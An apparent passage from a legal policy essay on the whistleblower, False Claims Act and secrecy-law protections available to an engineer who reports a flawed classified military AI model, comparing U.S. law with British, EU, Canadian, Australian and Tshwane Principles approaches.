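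The suit ended without a trial, as did Schwartz's separate fraud case against Raytheon, which had built a competing kill vehicle. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2005) upheld the dismissal because she had not shown that the parties could litigate without privileged material.

Berman had a good point about some of the allegations. A jury could have compared what the contractors told the government in August 1997 with what they admitted the following April, perhaps without learning how the software worked. But the jury would have needed to know which decoys fooled the software to decide whether it could tell a warhead from a decoy, and an enemy would want to know that too. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss everything, so nobody found out how much of the case could have gone ahead.

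### The False Claims Act on a classified AI contract

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An engineer would file her complaint under seal and give the Justice Department a written account of her evidence. The company would not learn of the suit while the department decided whether to take it over. The department officially has 60 days to decide but often takes years.

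A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The person who sued receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case, and 25 to 30 percent if she wins without it. Suppose an AI company collected $10 million for a model by lying about its error rate, and the model was worthless to the Army. The company would owe $30 million before penalties, and the engineer who sued would receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million of that if the government joined.

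In another case against TRW, Richard Bagley, a former finance director in its space division, accused the company in 1994 of overcharging the government. The Department of Justice joined his suit, and TRW's new owner, Northrop Grumman, settled for $111 million. Bagley's reward was $27.2 million, or 24.5 percent of the settlement, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Northrop Grumman pays $111 million to settle qui tam case*. Schwartz had neither the financial evidence nor the government support that Bagley had. Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of qui tam cases succeed when the Justice Department does not join them.

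An AI case would face obstacles besides secrecy. Under many prototype agreements, companies promise effort rather than results, so a company could repeat the Army's "best efforts" argument from 1999. The engineer would then need to show a specific lie, such as an altered test score, because a model's poor performance would not be enough.

The lie must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if officials knew the truth and kept paying, their payments are strong evidence that the lie did not matter. If an Army program office is eager for the model and already knows it merges reports, it could defeat her case by renewing the contract. Steven Mateski, a former Raytheon engineer, sued over satellite sensors in 2006. More than a decade later, a judge dismissed his $1 billion case because he had not adequately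 alleged a false claim or shown that Raytheon's conduct affected payment, according to Reuters' *Raytheon whistleblower lawsuit dismissed*.

The government can also end a fraud suit over the engineer's objection, without proving that the state secrets privilege applies. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that judges should grant such requests in all but the most exceptional cases. Law360's *Gov't Gets Raytheon FCA Suit Tossed Over Classified Info* reports that a California judge, at the government's urging, dismissed a suit alleging that a project missed its specifications. The reward system is also under challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that it unconstitutionally gives private people the president's power to enforce the law, although most courts have rejected that argument.

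Cases about broken security promises may be the best guide for AI cases. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over claims that they had not met cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. If a contract required a company to run specified safety tests before each update, and the company certified tests it had skipped, an engineer could use test records to prove the certification false without revealing what the model did for the Army. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contractors Are Silencing Their Cybersecurity Watchdogs* (2025), an opinion article by the whistleblower lawyer Matthew LaGarde, warns that security staff who refuse to approve inaccurate assessments increasingly suffer retaliation. LaGarde relies on cases from his own practice, which may not show a wider trend.

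The engineer's retaliation claim is separate and easier to sustain because it belongs to her, not the government. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *US Ex Rel. Ridenour v. Kaiser-Hill Co., LLC* (2001), former workers alleged fraud over security at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons site. The court dismissed the fraud claims at the government's request but ordered the companies to answer a claim that they had forced an employee to resign. An AI engineer in the same position would lose any reward but could still seek her job and double back pay. If she earned $300,000 a year, double back pay for a year out of work would be $600,000, plus interest.

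To win a retaliation case, the engineer would have to show that she was trying to stop fraud and that the company punished her for it. Her emails, her performance reviews and the manager's instruction to leave the fault out of the status report until the contract renewal might be enough. The government could still claim the state secrets privilege, as it did against Sibel Edmonds, but it would find it harder to argue that a jury needed to know how the model worked. Her chances would be better if she had kept classified details out of her written objections from the beginning.

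## How Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia treat the same engineer

Under American law, the engineer at the Army command can get a jury trial in which the jury is not allowed to see the evidence. Other democracies have reconciled secrecy with workers' rights differently. Suppose her company posts her to a British Army logistics command instead, where she finds the same merged reports, objects to her manager in writing and loses her job.

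### Britain's general law

Britain has one whistleblower law for almost all workers. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added its rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Those rules cover the engineer at the Army command on the same terms as her colleague who sells the model to insurers.

She must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. It must also tend to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, environmental damage, a danger to the health or safety of "any individual", or the deliberate concealment of one of these. She would not have to argue that soldiers are members of the public, because a danger to one convoy driver is enough. British tribunals also treat contract terms as legal obligations, so she could report a military unit for breaking usage limits in an AI supplier's contract.

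The law is less helpful to an engineer who warns of an unlikely catastrophe. It covers a danger that exists or is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penta* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of law, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. An engineer who fears a 1-in-1,000 disaster could argue that people can be in danger even when they will probably escape harm, but she would still have a difficult case.

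A report to her employer counts whether or not her manager is responsible for dealing with misconduct. She can also tell a lawyer or a regulator designated for the subject. She can go to a newspaper in some circumstances, such as when her employer has already received the same report, but only if going public is reasonable and she doesn't do it for personal gain. The law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so secrecy law limits what she can say about a classified system.

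British law can also treat the customer as her employer. If her company supplies her to the Ministry of Defence and the ministry substantially sets her working terms, she may have a claim against the ministry. The American defense contractor statute gives her no claim against the Army official who wanted her gone. But the British rule may help few engineers at AI companies, because the company will usually set their terms itself.

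An employment tribunal would hear her case without a jury. She would win a claim for whistleblowing dismissal only if the disclosure was the only or principal reason the company fired her, according to *Interveners Case Rice v Wicked Vision Ltd*, a court filing. If her missed deadlines mattered more to the company than her objection, she would lose that claim, though she could still win under the American contributing-factor test. The filing also notes that compensation is uncapped. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal and appears likely to win, the tribunal can order the company to keep paying her until the hearing. It can later order reinstatement, but the company can refuse and pay extra compensation.

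### Clearances and closed hearings

A British tribunal has ruled against the government for removing a whistleblower's security clearance, a ruling that *Egan* would probably have prevented in the United States. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office civil servant, told the BBC about the chaotic evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The department removed her clearance and dismissed her after a BBC journalist accidentally revealed her identity. In February 2025 the tribunal found both actions unlawful, as Markson (2025) reported in *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*.

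The tribunal upheld Stewart's whistleblowing complaint about the clearance but rejected her claim of automatic unfair dismissal, according to The Independent. She won her claim of ordinary unfair dismissal. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and she was a civil servant, so it does not settle how a tribunal would treat a private company that dismissed an engineer because the ministry had withdrawn her clearance.

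Such a company might rely on section 10 of the Employment Tribunals Act 1996, which requires a tribunal to dismiss an unfair dismissal claim if the employer acted to safeguard national security. BAA, a private airport operator, used this defense after the government refused to clear a Heathrow security guard and would not explain why. Personnel Today reported that the tribunal dismissed the guard's claim and that she appealed. An AI engineer could argue that national security required her company to take her off the Army's network but not to fire her, because the company had commercial work she could do.

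British tribunals can also hear secret evidence in closed hearings, which exclude the employee and her lawyer. A security-cleared "special advocate" represents her interests but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with her after seeing it. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in 2011 in a case brought by Tariq, an immigration officer who alleged discrimination after losing his clearance. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, the Home Office attributed its decisions to his association with people suspected of terrorism.

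Tribunals can use special national security procedures in disputes with private employers too, according to the *Employment Relations Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*. In April 2026 an appeal tribunal ruled that a law protecting the secrecy of intercepted communications does not always require a tribunal to exclude employees from the whole hearing, the Law Gazette reported. A closed hearing is unfair to an excluded engineer who could have spotted a false statement about her own logs, but it lets her claim continue where an American judge might dismiss it.

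### Work for the intelligence services

The engineer may have no whistleblower protection at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Section 193 of the Employment Rights Act removes the protection from employment "for the purposes of" GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. That wording is not limited to the agencies' own staff, so a company would argue that it covers an engineer it had posted there. At the NSA, by contrast, a statute at least makes it unlawful to punish her.

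The British exclusion names only three organizations, while the American intelligence exception covers 18. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, is not among the British three, so an engineer there appears to keep the general law's protection. Her American counterpart at the Defense Intelligence Agency loses the right to a jury.

### The Official Secrets Act

Britain's *Official Secrets Act 1989* applies to any "government contractor", which includes a person employed to provide goods or services to the armed forces. The engineer commits a crime if she makes a damaging disclosure about defense or intelligence without lawful authority. A disclosure can count as damaging if it harms, or is likely to harm, the armed forces' ability to do their work. A newspaper article explaining how to make the model merge reports could meet that test.

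A minister can also serve her with a renewable five-year written notice if her work is connected with the intelligence services. While the notice applies, she commits a crime if she discloses any intelligence information from that work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm.

Telling her manager about the fault is probably lawful because it is part of her job, unless an official restriction forbids it. Telling the official who manages the contract should be lawful for the same reason. To tell anyone else, she needs an "official authorisation". The act lets a government contractor give one, so her company might be able to authorize a briefing for its own cleared safety team. But a company can also impose restrictions, and the act gives her no right to take secrets to an independent investigator comparable to an American inspector general.

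The maximum sentence for an unlawful disclosure under the British act is two years, compared with ten years per count under the American Espionage Act. The British act covers disclosures made abroad by British citizens and government servants, but not those made by a contractor's foreign employees. This gap matters because the industry's staff often work from California. An American engineer who revealed British secrets from San Francisco would not break the act's main provisions, although she might break American law.

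British courts, like American ones, do not allow a public-interest defense to these charges. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, faced three charges under the act for disclosing information from his work, according to 5RB's *R v Shayler* (2002). The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the relevant sections allowed no such defense and were compatible with the right to free expression, according to LCCSA's summary, *R v DAVID MICHAEL SHAYLER (2002)*. The judges reasoned that the ban was not absolute because Shayler could have asked for permission to speak and challenged a refusal in court. An engineer could spend months on that process while a faulty model continues to guide convoys.

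### The Law Commission's proposals

In September 2020 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, proposed letting defendants argue that a disclosure was in the public interest. They would have to prove that both the recipient's knowing the information and the manner of the disclosure were in the public interest. *Protection of official data* also recommended an independent commissioner to investigate concerns from public servants and civilians. The commissioner could legally compel cooperation, and a person who disagreed with the result could appeal to a tribunal.

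Other parts of the package were harsher. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a contractor's leak caused damage, only that the contractor had a guilty state of mind, and Parliament would consider longer sentences. The commission also proposed letting some people show secrets to a security-vetted lawyer with approved premises.

In its May 2021 response, the UK government welcomed the proposal to drop the damage requirement but doubted the public-interest defense. It argued that a person planning a leak could "rarely (if ever)" judge whether the benefit outweighed the harm, and that a later conviction could not undo the damage. Opponents of a public-interest defense in the United States make much the same argument. It is a weak objection to the commissioner, who would have the access a leaker lacks and could investigate without publishing anything.

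The government decided in 2022 not to change the act. In *Legislation to counter state threats* it promised updated guidance to give staff and contractors safe ways to raise concerns. Ministers still had no plans for secrecy reform in March 2026, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026). A separate review of the general whistleblower law may change more. In April ministers said they would consult on it that summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). mind HR's *Great Britain* later reported that the consultation had launched.

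### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules for national laws. It protects employees, self-employed people and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. If the engineer showed that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court would have to presume that the company retaliated unless it proved that it had another reason. She would have less to prove at first than under the American contributing-factor test.

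The directive protects her much less when her work is secret. It leaves national security to member states and does not affect their laws on classified information. It also excludes reports about defense procurement unless EU procurement rules cover the contract. If they do, she might be able to report that her company lied to win the contract, but she still could not reveal classified details. National laws have followed these limits. Germany's excludes information about military matters that affect essential security interests, and France's excludes national defense secrets.

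Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. An engineer who reports that a ministry's targeting system is unsafe therefore cannot rely on this extension.

The engineer may be able to rely on the EU's AI Act if the same fault exists in a commercial product. The act's military exclusion also refers to AI systems, while developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. If her company sells its model in Europe and has ignored evidence that the model deceives users, she could report a failure to assess that risk without mentioning the military customer.

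The whistleblower clause took effect before many of the rules it is meant to support. An amendment that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 delays most duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. Until a duty applies, a company's failure to meet it may not count as a breach that an employee can report.

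### Canada and Australia

Canada has a narrow public-interest defense for some people who reveal its most sensitive secrets. The government can bind a contractor's employee to secrecy for life by serving her with a notice. To use the defense against a charge it covers, she must show that she acted to reveal a crime by someone working for the government, and that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. Unless she needed to speak out to prevent death or serious injury, she must also have gone first to a senior official and then to an independent review agency, and given each a reasonable time to respond.

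The defense would not help with the merged summaries, because they are not a crime. Canada's main federal whistleblower act is for public servants, but it also bars private employers from punishing someone for giving its commissioner information about wrongdoing in government. Wrongdoing under the act includes a "substantial and specific danger", the same phrase as in American law.

Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 treats the staff of government contractors as public officials when they work on a government contract. They can report conduct that unreasonably increases a risk to someone's health or safety, which fits an unlikely AI danger better than the American wording does. They are immune from prosecution for making a valid disclosure. The act sometimes lets them go public after an internal report fails, but never with intelligence information. It does not cover an intelligence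 agency's proper performance of its functions. Complaints about those agencies can go to a dedicated inspector-general.

The immunity is also limited outside intelligence work. Richard Boyle, a tax official, secretly recorded conversations and photographed documents before reporting aggressive debt collection. An appeals court held in 2024 that the immunity covered his report but not how he gathered evidence for it. An engineer who copied model logs to support a complaint could have the same problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Public sector whistleblower reforms* describes a 2025 draft bill that would create a Whistleblower Ombudsman and simplify the act.

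### The Tshwane Principles

The most detailed international proposal is the Tshwane Principles of 2013, which 22 organizations and academic centers drafted in consultation with more than 500 experts. No government has to follow them. They define "public personnel" to include contractors and subcontractors, so the AI engineer would have the same rights as a civil servant, even when working for an intelligence agency.

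The principles recommend protecting reports of dangers to public health and safety, as well as crimes, human rights violations and mismanagement. An engineer would first report internally or to an independent oversight body. She could go public if that failed or if there was an imminent risk to life, but should reveal only what was necessary. Even if she broke those rules, a court should let her argue that the public benefit outweighed the harm. The British government's objection to a public-interest defense also applies here.

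### What American law lacks and what it does better

The table compares an engineer on an ordinary defense contract outside the intelligence agencies. The last column covers crimes of revealing secrets.

| Place | Can she report a danger that breaks no law? | Who decides a dismissal claim? | Is there a public-interest defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if substantial and specific | A jury, if either side asks | No |
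| Britain | Yes, if it threatens any individual | An employment tribunal | No |
| EU minimum rules | Usually not | National courts | Left to member states |
| Canada | Sometimes, if it concerns government wrongdoing | Usually a civil court | For some charges, if she reveals a crime |
| Australia | Yes, including an unreasonable increase in risk | A federal court | Immunity for valid disclosures |

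The United States has no general whistleblower law like Britain's, no presumption of retaliation like the EU's and no immunity like Australia's. It also lacks closed hearings with a security-cleared advocate, which might help the engineer most because the state secrets privilege can otherwise end her case before a jury hears it.

American law is stronger in other ways. Unlike British law, it lets an engineer on an ordinary defense contract report classified details to an inspector general and challenge her dismissal before a jury.
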